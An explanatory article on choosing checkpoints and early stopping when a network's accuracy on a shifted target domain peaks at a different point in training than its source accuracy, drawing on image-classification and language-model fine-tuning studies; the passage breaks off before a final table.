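# Checkpoint selection and early stopping when accuracy on the target domain peaks at a different time

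## Checkpoints, early stopping and accuracy on a new domain

A neural network changes as it trains, so engineers save copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. They usually keep the checkpoint that scores best on a held-out part of the training data. Early stopping means ending the training when that score stops improving.

Both practices assume that the network will be used on data much like its training data, but often it isn't. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives the examples of driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light or weather, and medical systems that work at the hospital whose data trained them but fail at other health centres. Accuracy on the new data can peak earlier or later in training than accuracy on the old data. The usual practice then keeps a checkpoint that is less accurate on the new data than another from the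 same run.

### What happens in a training run

A network's output depends on its weights, the numbers, often many millions, that training adjusts. A training run starts from some initial weights and repeats a short cycle. The network produces answers for a small batch of examples. The training program then computes a loss, a number that grows with the error in those answers, and shifts the weights slightly to lower it. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Engineers commonly save a checkpoint at the end of each epoch and measure its accuracy, the share of examples it classifies correctly.

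Many networks are trained in two stages. Pretraining uses a very large, general dataset, such as millions of photographs or a large part of the text on the web. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset for one task. A pretrained network can already be useful on kinds of data that the fine-tuning dataset lacks, so fine-tuning can damage existing abilities as well as add new ones.

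The examples are split into separate training, validation and test sets. Only the training set is used to update the weights. Scores on the validation set guide decisions about the run, including which checkpoint to choose. The test set is not used for any of these decisions, because a score used to make a choice tends to make the chosen option look better than it is. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) describes a trade-off in the size of the validation set. A small set gives a noisy score that can end a run at the wrong time, while a large one leaves fewer examples for training.

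Early stopping is used to limit overfitting. The training loss keeps falling throughout the run, but the loss on held-out examples may level off and then rise as the network fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere, such as wrong labels. According to *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. Early stopping therefore helps a good deal when labels are noisy, but does little when they are clean and the classes are truly separable.

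### Halting a run and keeping an earlier checkpoint

Prechelt's 1998 chapter *Early Stopping* begins with the simplest method, which is to set aside about a third of the training data for validation, check the error on it every few epochs, stop as soon as the error is higher than at the previous check, and keep the weights from that previous check. Real validation curves are too bumpy for this. One that Prechelt plotted had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The first deep dip came at epoch 45 and the lowest point at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping soon after the first deep dip, and it lowered the validation error by 1.1%.

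The common remedy is a patience window. With a patience of T epochs, the rule halts the run if no score since T epochs ago is strictly better than the score at that point. In an example from *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024), a rule with a patience of 20 halts a run at epoch 70 and returns the weights from epoch 50. With a patience of 40, the same run continues past the stretch without improvement until epoch 140, and the rule returns the weights from epoch 100, which have a lower validation loss.

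No patience setting is safe in general, because the validation error of very large networks can fall, rise and fall again, or drop suddenly after a long plateau. For this reason, the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) recommends early stopping mostly for small datasets.

People use "early stopping" to mean either halting a run early, which saves computing time but produces no later checkpoints, or finishing the run and then keeping an earlier checkpoint. A patience rule usually combines the two by halting the run and returning the best checkpoint so far. However, the *EarlyStopping* routine in the Keras programming library halts the run and by default keeps the weights from the last epoch. In the example with a patience of 20, that would be epoch 70 instead of the best epoch, 50. Users have to switch on a separate option to get the best epoch back.

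Using validation accuracy to decide when to stop training can lose more test accuracy than using it only to choose a checkpoint from a finished run. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks for a fixed number of epochs, recorded validation and test scores at every epoch, and then worked out what a patience of 20 would have done. They measured the shortfall in test accuracy as a share of the best test accuracy in the full run. For small networks trained with the standard loss on 26 tabular datasets, choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy from the finished run gave a shortfall of 10.4% at the 95th percentile, meaning that one run in twenty did worse. When validation accuracy also decided when to stop, the figure rose to 19.8%. For a larger network on two image datasets, the corresponding figures were 1.8% and 3.0%. These are bad cases, not typical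 ones, but the validation and test data came from the same domain in all of them, so some loss from choosing a checkpoint is normal even without a change of domain.

### Source and target domains

The source domain is the distribution that the training data and the ordinary validation data come from. Many papers call it in-distribution, or ID. The target domain is a different distribution on which people will use or test the network, and it is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the extreme example of a picture of Saturn among pictures of cats, but much milder changes also count as OOD and are enough to lower accuracy.

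One well-studied pair of test sets comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a second test set as close to the original as they could. They drew from the same pool of 80 million web images and matched the proportions of the search keywords behind the original photographs. One author picked candidate images, another reviewed them, and the team removed near-duplicates of the old ones. The new set has about 2,000 photographs, and later papers call it CIFAR-10.1.

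All 30 models tested scored lower on the new photographs. Two common families of image network, VGG and ResNet, fell from about 93% to about 85%, and the best model fell from 97% to 93%. Random variation in which images were sampled could explain little more than one percentage point of the drop, and re-tuning one model's training settings recovered only about 0.6 points. So CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 are different domains, source and target, although a person would struggle to say how their images differ.

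The same experiment is also the best argument for the usual practice. The models kept nearly the same order on the new photographs as on the old, so choosing the model with the highest source accuracy would also have chosen the best one on the target. But the experiment compared finished models, most of them of different designs, so it doesn't show whether source accuracy ranks the checkpoints of a single run equally well.

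### The selection gap

Write A_S(t) for the accuracy of the checkpoint from epoch t on the source domain, and A_T(t) for its accuracy on the target domain. Source validation is the practice of choosing the checkpoint with the highest A_S on held-out source data. Call its epoch t_S. The oracle checkpoint is the one with the highest measured A_T, and finding it takes labelled examples from the target domain. The selection gap is the difference in target accuracy between the two:

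selection gap = max A_T(t) − A_T(t_S), with the maximum taken over all checkpoints t in the run.

Apicella and colleagues use nearly the same subtraction, but divide by the best score and take both scores on source data.

Some theory supports source validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that it assumes similar distributions in training and testing, and they cite a result that bounds the error on a target domain by the error on the source plus a measure of how far the two domains diverge. Such a bound limits how bad the chosen checkpoint can be, but source and target accuracy can still peak at different epochs.

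The table below gives invented figures for one run with five checkpoints, tested on three different target domains. All entries are percentages.

| Epoch | Source accuracy A_S | A_T where the target peaks earlier | A_T where the target peaks later | A_T where the target has no trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 66 |
| 2 | 86 | 74 | 63 | 69 |
| 3 | 90 | 72 | 67 | 65 |
| 4 | 92 | 69 | 70 | 68 |
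| 5 | 91 | 66 | 73 | 66 |

Source accuracy is highest at epoch 4, so source validation keeps that checkpoint whichever target the network will face.

When target accuracy peaks earlier, the best checkpoint is epoch 2, with 74%. Epoch 4 reaches 69%, so the selection gap is 5 points. Source accuracy rose by 6 points between those epochs, so the engineer could not have told from the source scores that the network was getting worse on the target domain.

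Where the target peaks later, target accuracy is 73% at epoch 5, 3 points higher than the 70% at epoch 4. A patience of one epoch would end this run at epoch 5, when source accuracy falls from 92% to 91%, even though target accuracy is still rising. If target accuracy would have reached 78% at epoch 8, a gap computed from the five existing checkpoints understates the accuracy lost to the stopping rule. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark of time-series tasks, gives a reason to distrust early checkpoints in some settings. Early in training, a network can learn shortcuts that give very high accuracy on the training domains and very low accuracy on the test domain. Early stopping on source validation favours checkpoints from that phase, so one of the benchmark's selection rules considers only the final checkpoint.

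The last column fluctuates without a trend. Its highest value is 69%, at epoch 2, and the gap is 1 point, but this doesn't help an engineer decide when to stop the next run. The 69% may also be luck. Recht and colleagues calculated that with 2,000 test images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of more than a point in each direction, and near 70% the interval is about two points each way. If the true gap is zero, this noise can only push the measured gap up, because the formula subtracts one checkpoint's score from the highest score in the run and so never gives a negative number. A positive gap in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the two peaks really differ.

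The distance between the peaks is also a poor predictor of how much target accuracy is lost by selecting on source validation. If target accuracy is nearly flat around its maximum, the selected checkpoint can be many epochs from the peak and lose almost nothing. If target accuracy falls steeply, a checkpoint two epochs from the peak can be 5 points less accurate, as in the invented run.

Published oracle results also need careful interpretation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow their oracle only one measurement of target accuracy for each setting of the training options, taken at the final checkpoint, to limit how much it can exploit the target labels. This restriction is sensible for comparing training methods, but the results don't cover earlier checkpoints, so they can't be used to measure the selection gap within a run.

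The gap concerns only target accuracy, not effective robustness. Effective robustness is how far a model's target accuracy exceeds the level that a baseline fitted to many other models predicts from its source accuracy. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that effective robustness can fade during fine-tuning while source and target accuracy are both still rising. An engineer who stops training when effective robustness peaks may therefore give up target accuracy.

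Whether this should change how people train networks depends on how large the selection gap is in real runs, and whether the target peak falls on the same side of the source peak more often than chance would explain. It also depends on whether engineers can measure something during training that shows when target accuracy has peaked, which would close the gap without the full set of target labels that an oracle needs.

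## Effective robustness, and why its peak is not the peak of target accuracy

A network that scores 90% on its source domain and 83% on a target domain has lost 7 points. Whether that is a good result depends on how much other networks lose. Across many designs and training methods, an image network's source accuracy closely predicts its target accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) used this relationship as the baseline for effective robustness. Among the more accurate networks in that study, those with positive effective robustness were mainly ones trained on far more data than the standard training set contains, though extra data did not guarantee it.

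### The formula and a worked example

For a network f, effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)),

where acc_in is source accuracy, acc_out is target accuracy and β is the baseline. To find the baseline, researchers test a set of reference models on both domains and convert every accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)). The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 97% to 98% counts for more than a step from 57% to 58%. They then fit a straight line to the converted figures and turn its predictions back into percentages. With CIFAR-10 as the source and CIFAR-10.1 as the target, Andreassen and colleagues found that such a line accounts for 99.8% of the variation between models, against 98.1% for a line through the raw percentages. Their line is

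logit(β) = 0.8318 × logit(acc_in) − 0.4736.

At a source accuracy of 90%, the logit is ln 9, or 2.197. The line gives 0.8318 × 2.197 − 0.4736 = 1.354, or a predicted target accuracy of 79.5%. At a source accuracy of 97%, the prediction is 91.8%. The table applies the line to three checkpoints of an invented run.

| Checkpoint | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
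|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 83 | 79.5 | 3.5 |
| Middle | 94 | 88 | 86.0 | 2.0 |
| Last | 97 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0 |

From the early checkpoint to the last, the network gains 8.8 points of target accuracy and loses all 3.5 points of its effective robustness. Keeping the early checkpoint because it was "more robust" would mean about twice as many errors on the target domain, 17% instead of 8%.

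Effective robustness and target accuracy peak at different times because the baseline is steep. Near 90% source accuracy, the baseline rises by about 1.5 points for each additional point of source accuracy, and near 97% by about 2.1. Effective robustness falls unless target accuracy rises at least as fast. In the invented run, target accuracy rises by 8.8 points while the baseline rises by 12.3, so effective robustness falls by 3.5 points.

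The formula also implies that if source accuracy rises throughout a run, target accuracy peaks at the same checkpoint as effective robustness or at a later one. Every checkpoint before the peak of effective robustness has lower source accuracy, and so a lower baseline. If the target accuracy of one of them were at least as high as at the peak, its effective robustness would be higher than the peak value, which is impossible. Stopping at the peak of effective robustness can therefore be too early for target accuracy, but not too late.

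### Effective robustness from epoch to epoch

Andreassen and colleagues at Google measured how effective robustness changes over whole fine-tuning runs. They took six widely used image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned Big Transfer (BiT) networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. These had been pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. In most of the BiT runs, the team trained only a new final layer, a method called linear probing.

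The target for CIFAR-10 was CIFAR-10.1. ImageNet had three targets: ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set; ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes; and ImageNet-R, which has paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The team measured source and target accuracy after every epoch and usually repeated each run five times.

In the pretrained networks, effective robustness started near zero, rose to a peak partway through fine-tuning, and then faded. Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point. Changing the learning rate, changing the loss function, or training the whole network instead of just the final layer made little difference to this pattern.

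The height of the peak varied more. Larger networks and those pretrained on larger, more diverse data generally peaked higher. BiT networks pretrained on larger fractions of JFT also peaked higher, up to 32 million images. Beyond that the effect levelled off, perhaps because the number of pretraining steps was the same for every fraction. The exception was the smallest BiT network, which peaked highest when pretrained on the smallest dataset, and the team could not explain why. Adding a round of training on ImageNet between ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point.

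The choice of fine-tuning examples also affected effective robustness. The team fine-tuned networks on the 5,000 hardest, the 5,000 easiest or 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images, with difficulty measured by a published score. Training on the hardest images gave the highest effective robustness, but those networks ended with lower source accuracy than the networks trained on random images.

Effective robustness faded completely on some targets but not on others. One large BiT network, fine-tuned on ImageNet, ended with none on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, where its accuracy levelled off at around 60%. Andreassen and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

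The team writes that networks lose effective robustness "even as both the ID and OOD accuracies of the model simultaneously increase". The models with the highest target accuracy have no effective robustness.

The peak in effective robustness comes partly from how the measure is calculated. If a network's source and target accuracy were always equal, its effective robustness by the CIFAR-10 line would be about 1 point at 10% accuracy, 14 points at 72% and 5 points at 97%. Even this ideal network would show a rise and a fall. When Andreassen and colleagues divided the effective robustness of BiT networks by this ideal value, the mid-training peak disappeared, and the ratio mostly declined from the start. Because the timing of the peak depends partly on the calculation, it is a poor guide to when to stop training.

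The team also tried to keep effective robustness high to the end of training, and every attempt failed:

- **Replay.** They mixed ImageNet images into the CIFAR-10 training, so that a small ResNet would not forget what it had learned. Without replay, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With replay it ended at 63%, but the network kept no more effective robustness.
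- **Class mapping.** They matched the ten CIFAR-10 classes to ImageNet classes, so that fine-tuning could start from the pretrained final layer instead of a random one. This made no significant difference, even together with replay or with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights.
- **Difficulty schedules.** They removed the easy images gradually until only 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 hard ones remained, which had no effect. Switching an already accurate network to hard images did raise effective robustness, but it lowered source accuracy.

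### Does source validation give up robustness?

These curves suggest an argument against source validation. Effective robustness peaks partway through fine-tuning, but source accuracy peaks near the end, so source validation selects a late checkpoint instead of an earlier, more robust one from the same run.

The timing is right for pretrained networks but does not apply to networks trained from scratch, which have no effective robustness to lose. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, pretrained networks lose only part of their effective robustness.

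A model can have more effective robustness and still be worse on the target domain. Andreassen and colleagues describe a simple way to create effective robustness: answer a random subset of questions with a good model and the rest with a bad one. If half the answers of a network with 97% source accuracy and 91.8% target accuracy are replaced with random guesses among the ten classes, its source accuracy falls to 53.5% and its target accuracy to 50.9%. The baseline target accuracy at 53.5% source accuracy is only 41.2%, so the damaged network has 9.7 points of effective robustness where the original had none, even though it is far less accurate on the target domain.

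The argument holds in a relative sense. An early checkpoint can have higher target accuracy than ordinary networks with the same source accuracy, and the checkpoint chosen by source validation may no longer have this advantage. This matters for studying what pretraining contributes, and perhaps for combining several networks. At its peak effective robustness, one BiT network correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet images that every reference model got wrong, so its mistakes differed from theirs. But an engineer deploying one checkpoint from one run is worse off with the later checkpoint only if target accuracy has also fallen.

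### CLIP: a case where target accuracy falls

Target accuracy does fall when people fine-tune some versions of CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without fine-tuning. A program turns each class name into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the caption that CLIP scores as closest to the image. Fine-tuning can start from this zero-shot classifier, which is then the checkpoint at epoch 0.

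In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned all the weights of a large CLIP network on ImageNet. They tested it on the three targets already described, and also on ImageNet Sketch (drawings) and ImageNet-A (photographs that an older network misclassified).

| Test set | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
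| ImageNet (source) | 76.6 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 63.3 | −5.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.6 | 65.4 | −12.2 |
| Average of the five targets | 73.3 | 68.6 | −4.7 |

If these were the only two checkpoints, source validation would keep the fine-tuned one. The selection gap would be zero on ImageNetV2, 12.2 points on ImageNet-A and 4.7 points on the average. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) reports similar figures for two smaller CLIP networks, whose average target accuracy fell from 48.7% to 44.2% and from 58.4% to 52.8%.

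Gentler adaptation reduces target accuracy less. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the final layer, average target accuracy fell only from 73.4% to 72.6%, and source accuracy still reached 85.2%. OpenAI's original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), likewise reports a gain of 9.2 points on ImageNet and a slight decrease in average accuracy on the shifted test sets.

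The damage was hard to detect from source accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP network at two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten, and the resulting networks differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on the targets. Over a wider range, raising the learning rate improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and cut target accuracy by 8, so choosing the rate by source accuracy would have favored a worse value for the targets.

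Fine-tuning can also raise CLIP's target accuracy. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 rose from 92.5% to 95.9%. On satellite images, where the zero-shot network was weak, accuracy in the worst-scoring region of the world rose from 23.8% to 46.0%.

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) has the widest comparison, covering 16 CLIP networks with different designs and pretraining data, each fine-tuned on ImageNet. Effective robustness fell in all 16. Average accuracy on the same five targets, rounded to whole percentages, fell in eight, rose in four and stayed the same in four. The table shows one network of each kind, with effective robustness calculated from the paper's baseline (slope 0.76, intercept −1.49).

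| Network and pretraining data | Source accuracy (%) | Average target accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 63 → 78 | 50 → 45 | 25 → 8 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 60 → 76 | 48 → 48 | 25 → 13 |
| ResNet-50, YFCC-15M | 32 → 69 | 18 → 30 | 7 → 1 |

Fine-tuning lowered the first network's target accuracy by 5 points and raised the third's by 12, but an engineer who saw only the last column would conclude that it had harmed all three. The effect seems to depend largely on how good the network was before fine-tuning. All five networks pretrained on OpenAI's data lost target accuracy, while three of the four that gained had started at 27% or lower.

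The starting point may also explain why Andreassen and colleagues saw target accuracy rise. Most of their runs began with a random final layer, so accuracy at the first checkpoints could be little better than chance. Zero-shot CLIP begins with a working classifier, so fine-tuning can lower its target accuracy, for instance by distorting the features it learned in pretraining.

### Evidence from within the runs

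Comparing a zero-shot network with its fine-tuned version shows that target accuracy fell, but not when it fell, so the best checkpoint could be the zero-shot network or one from partway through fine-tuning.

*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) reports the accuracy of CLIP networks at successive stages of fine-tuning, both on the classes used for training and on classes left out of it. Late in training, accuracy on the training classes barely moved while accuracy on the unseen classes declined. The source score is therefore almost no help in choosing among the late checkpoints, although the choice affects accuracy on the unseen classes.

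In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned CLIP-type networks on bird photographs and tested, among other things, how well they matched photographs to written descriptions that left out the bird's name. In the clearest case, performance on birds outside the training set peaked around epoch 20, while the checkpoint that best matched training birds to their names was epoch 60. With other training methods and datasets, the peak came before, at or after the selected checkpoint. The test measures the use of descriptions, which is a narrower skill than classification.

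In a broader study, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found no early peak in target accuracy. They fine-tuned 231 models from an image network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, using seven methods that ranged from linear probing to updating every weight. Early in training, when accuracy changes fastest, they tested the models at least every few hundred steps.

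They measured two quantities that are both called robustness. Adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered very slightly to cause mistakes, peaked early with every method. On Caltech256, a set of everyday object photographs, it rose to about 25% at around step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90%.

Li and colleagues define out-of-distribution robustness as target accuracy. They fine-tuned on one of six image styles, such as clip art or real photographs, and tested on the other five. Target accuracy rose, levelled off below source accuracy and then tracked it. Both declined slightly after the network had converged, which Li and colleagues attribute to ordinary overfitting. In these runs, choosing the checkpoint by source validation would have sacrificed little target accuracy.

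This result does not contradict Andreassen and colleagues, because Li and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. Target accuracy can track source accuracy while effective robustness declines, as in the invented run. The study is less informative about late peaks, since the target tests were up to 20,000 steps apart by the end. But it shows that an early peak in adversarial robustness is no evidence of an early peak in target accuracy, even with the same pretrained network and fine-tuning methods.

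### Choosing the baseline

Effective robustness also depends on the source test set and reference models used for the baseline. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that changing the source test set can reverse a ranking. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP-style networks trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of images with text, and used ImageNetV2 as the target. The YFCC networks mostly looked more robust when the source test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet networks did when it came from YFCC.

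The reason is that a network tends to score lower on a source test that does not match its training data. The baseline then predicts a low target accuracy, which the network easily beats. Shi and colleagues therefore fitted a baseline to two source accuracies at once, x on ImageNet and y on the other training domain:

logit(β) = w_x × logit(x) + w_y × logit(y) + b.

Most of the apparent advantage disappeared. Average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00 for CLIP-style networks trained on LAION, another image–text collection, and from 2.59 points to 0.77 for the YFCC networks.

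The new baseline also changes how fine-tuning appears to affect effective robustness. With ImageNet as the only source test, the LAION networks averaged 5.96 points before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned networks averaged −1.29, an apparent loss. With both source tests, the averages are 0.00 and 2.01, so the loss disappears. The comparison is rough because the networks in the two groups may not correspond one to one, but it suggests that some of the effective robustness that fades during fine-tuning only reflected a mismatch between the pretraining data and the source test.

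Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge this result but keep ImageNet as their reference, because most zero-shot CLIP networks are clearly more robust than their fine-tuned versions by that measure. This reason explains their choice of question more than it rebuts the result. Shi and colleagues note that their method requires full knowledge of the training data, which rules out networks trained on private data, such as OpenAI's CLIP. For models trained on a single dataset, they recommend using both kinds of baseline.

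The replay experiment also suggests that the mismatch does not explain everything. If effective robustness only reflected accuracy on the pretraining domain, preserving that accuracy should have preserved some effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues used replay to keep most of the small ResNet's ImageNet accuracy but saw no benefit to effective robustness. Replay did not help a large BiT network either.

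Target accuracy is measured without a baseline, so the choice of reference models does not affect the fall from 73.3% to 68.6% in the large CLIP network or the rise from 18% to 30% in the ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M.

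## Fine-tuned language models whose performance outside the training task peaks early

Fine-tuning lowered the target accuracy of some CLIP networks, but most of that evidence comes from comparing a network before and after fine-tuning. Several teams have tested language models at many stages of training, and in some of their experiments target accuracy rises and then falls while source accuracy is still improving. The falls are in target accuracy itself, not in effective robustness.

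Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it further on example inputs paired with desired outputs, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. Many then add a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for generating correct answers and can recover some of the accuracy lost on the target domain during SFT.

### A card game with a changed rule

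Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked target accuracy most closely. They used GeneralPoints, a game in which the model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in the training examples but as 11, 12 and 13 in the target domain, and the other rules stay the same. For the cards 1, 3, K and 6, a correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24 under the training rule and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24 under the changed rule. A model that has learned arithmetic, and not just the habits of the training game, should be able to solve both.

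The team fine-tuned all the weights of two openly available models, LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested them on 234 problems. LLaMA's target accuracy peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and Qwen's at checkpoint 120 of 800.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, game and models, puts the peak roughly 20% of the way through training. LLaMA's target accuracy fell from 17.5% at the peak to 9.0% at the end, and Qwen's from 19.7% to 17.1%. If both papers used the same 234 problems, as seems likely from the percentages, LLaMA went from 41 correct answers to 21 and Qwen from 46 to 40. Chance could easily explain a difference of six problems, so the evidence for a real fall is much stronger for LLaMA. The two papers overlap so much that they amount to one line of evidence.

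The peak is also flatter than it seems when only one checkpoint is reported. In Jin, Luan and colleagues' detailed figures for early training, target accuracy was already 16.2% at checkpoint 60, only three problems short of the 17.5% at checkpoint 140, and it moved up and down by a few points in between. An engineer who stopped anywhere in that range would have lost little accuracy.

Much of the rise in accuracy before the plateau came from the model learning to format its answers. At checkpoint 10, about 80% of its attempts broke the required format, and it solved none of the target problems. By checkpoint 30, fewer than 1% broke the format and accuracy was 10%. The team attributes the gains after checkpoint 50 to better arithmetic.

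The usual signs of overfitting did not reveal the peak. Loss on held-out source problems did not turn upward, and source accuracy kept rising long after target accuracy had started to fall. Stopping at the lowest loss on target problems would have been too early, because that loss began to rise at around checkpoint 50, while target accuracy improved until checkpoint 140. Jin and colleagues explain this by two changes that happened together. The model became more likely to read a king as 10 when it should have been 13, and after such an error it assigns a very low probability to the rest of the expected answer, which raises the loss sharply. But when it read the cards correctly, it was more likely to find a valid equation.

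The paper also has figures, all percentages, for two longer series of checkpoints on the same game. The first is from Qwen, and the second served as the comparison for a modified training method.

| Checkpoint | Qwen run: source | Qwen run: target | Comparison run: source | Comparison run: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 24.8 | 16.2 |
| 400 | 32.5 | 15.4 | 37.6 | 11.5 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 64.0 | 6.0 |
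| 1,200 | 61.1 | 17.5 | 76.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | – | – |

In the comparison run, the number of correct target answers fell from 38 to 11 while source accuracy tripled. Source validation would have kept checkpoint 1,200, with a selection gap of 11.5 points. In the Qwen run, target accuracy fell to 12.0% at checkpoint 900, recovered to 17.9% at checkpoint 1,300 and then fell again. Source validation would have kept the last checkpoint, where target accuracy was about 7 points below the best, but with 234 problems each of these accuracies is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction.

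Jin and colleagues also tested both models on two other pairs of tasks. In one, they trained the models to give navigation instructions with compass directions and tested them with left and right. In the other, they trained the models to find the rank of a matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) and tested them on finding its determinant. The peak was not always early. Qwen's best checkpoints were 95, in a run that ended at about 100, and 650, in a run that ended at about 800. Stopping after 20% of the run, as the card game would suggest, would have been much too early for both.

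### A fall from the very beginning

To test a broader domain shift than a rule change in a card game, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen-2.5 on Open-R1, a public collection of worked reasoning problems. They measured source performance on six sets of mathematics problems and target performance on six tests covering graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness.

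| Model | Source average, best target checkpoint → end of SFT | Target average, best target checkpoint → end of SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.68 → 62.47 | 55.26 → 51.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 48.45 → 51.04 | 46.36 → 41.98 |

These target averages fell by more than 4 points, but they do not show an early peak. The scores the paper lists for the best target checkpoint match those it gives elsewhere for the model before fine-tuning, so the best checkpoint was number 0, as it can be for a zero-shot CLIP network.

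More detailed figures for the 3B model show the same pattern. The average of four target tests fell from 58.2 before fine-tuning to 53.4 at checkpoint 200, 50.5 at checkpoint 600 and 48.5 at checkpoint 2,400. About half of the fall happened by checkpoint 200. An engineer who expected target accuracy to rise at first, and waited for the rise to end before stopping, would have lost accuracy the whole time.

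As with CLIP, the starting point probably explains the difference from the card game. Qwen could already answer the general questions before training on any Open-R1 examples, whereas in the card game a model first had to learn the answer format.

The 3B model's gain in source accuracy also depends on the scoring method. The source averages in the table count a problem as solved if any of several attempts is correct. When each attempt is scored separately, the 3B model's average source accuracy fell from 26.7% to 25.7%, while the 7B model's rose from 36.5% to 37.8%. The 7B run is therefore the clearer case of source accuracy rising while target accuracy falls.

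### Mathematics training and other kinds of reasoning

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) independently found an early peak with different models and tasks. For *EvoLM*, they pretrained more than 100 language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what data each one was trained on. They then fine-tuned a model with one billion weights on 100,000 mathematics examples for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 epochs. The source tests were mathematics problems, and the target tests required reasoning about computer code, logic, tables and everyday facts.

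Source performance rose until about 8 epochs and then levelled off, while target performance peaked at 2 to 4 epochs and then declined. This result fits the common practice of fine-tuning language models for about three epochs.

The team trained a separate model for each number of epochs, rather than taking these figures from successive checkpoints of one run. In each run, it lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, to its final value. After 4 epochs of a 32-epoch run, the learning rate would still be much higher, so a checkpoint saved then might perform differently. The result is therefore direct evidence about how long to train, but only indirect evidence about which checkpoint to keep from a long run.

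### Biological reasoning

Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, ran the same kind of test in biology. Two of the team also worked on *EvoLM*. They connected language models to networks pretrained on biological data and fine-tuned them on three tasks:

- **DNA.** The model reads a normal and a mutated DNA sequence, with a description of the molecular pathway involved, and names the disease that the mutation contributes to. The target test uses pathways that do not occur in training.
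- **RNA.** Given a disease, a type of cell and data on gene activity, the model picks the most promising drug target from five genes. Four diseases form the source, and hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer, is the target.
- **Proteins.** The model predicts what a protein does. The target test uses two species that the training data leave out.

For DNA, Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of the two main models, improved its source accuracy from 72.4% after one epoch to 90.7% after 16. Its accuracy on the target rose from 68.1% after one epoch to a peak of 73.6% after four, but further training erased nearly all of that gain, bringing target accuracy down to 68.7% by epoch 32.

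The next table covers all six combinations of task and model. The DNA and RNA scores are percentages of correct answers. The protein scores use a different scale from 0 to 100, on which a model scores higher for predicting the right functions and lower for adding wrong ones.

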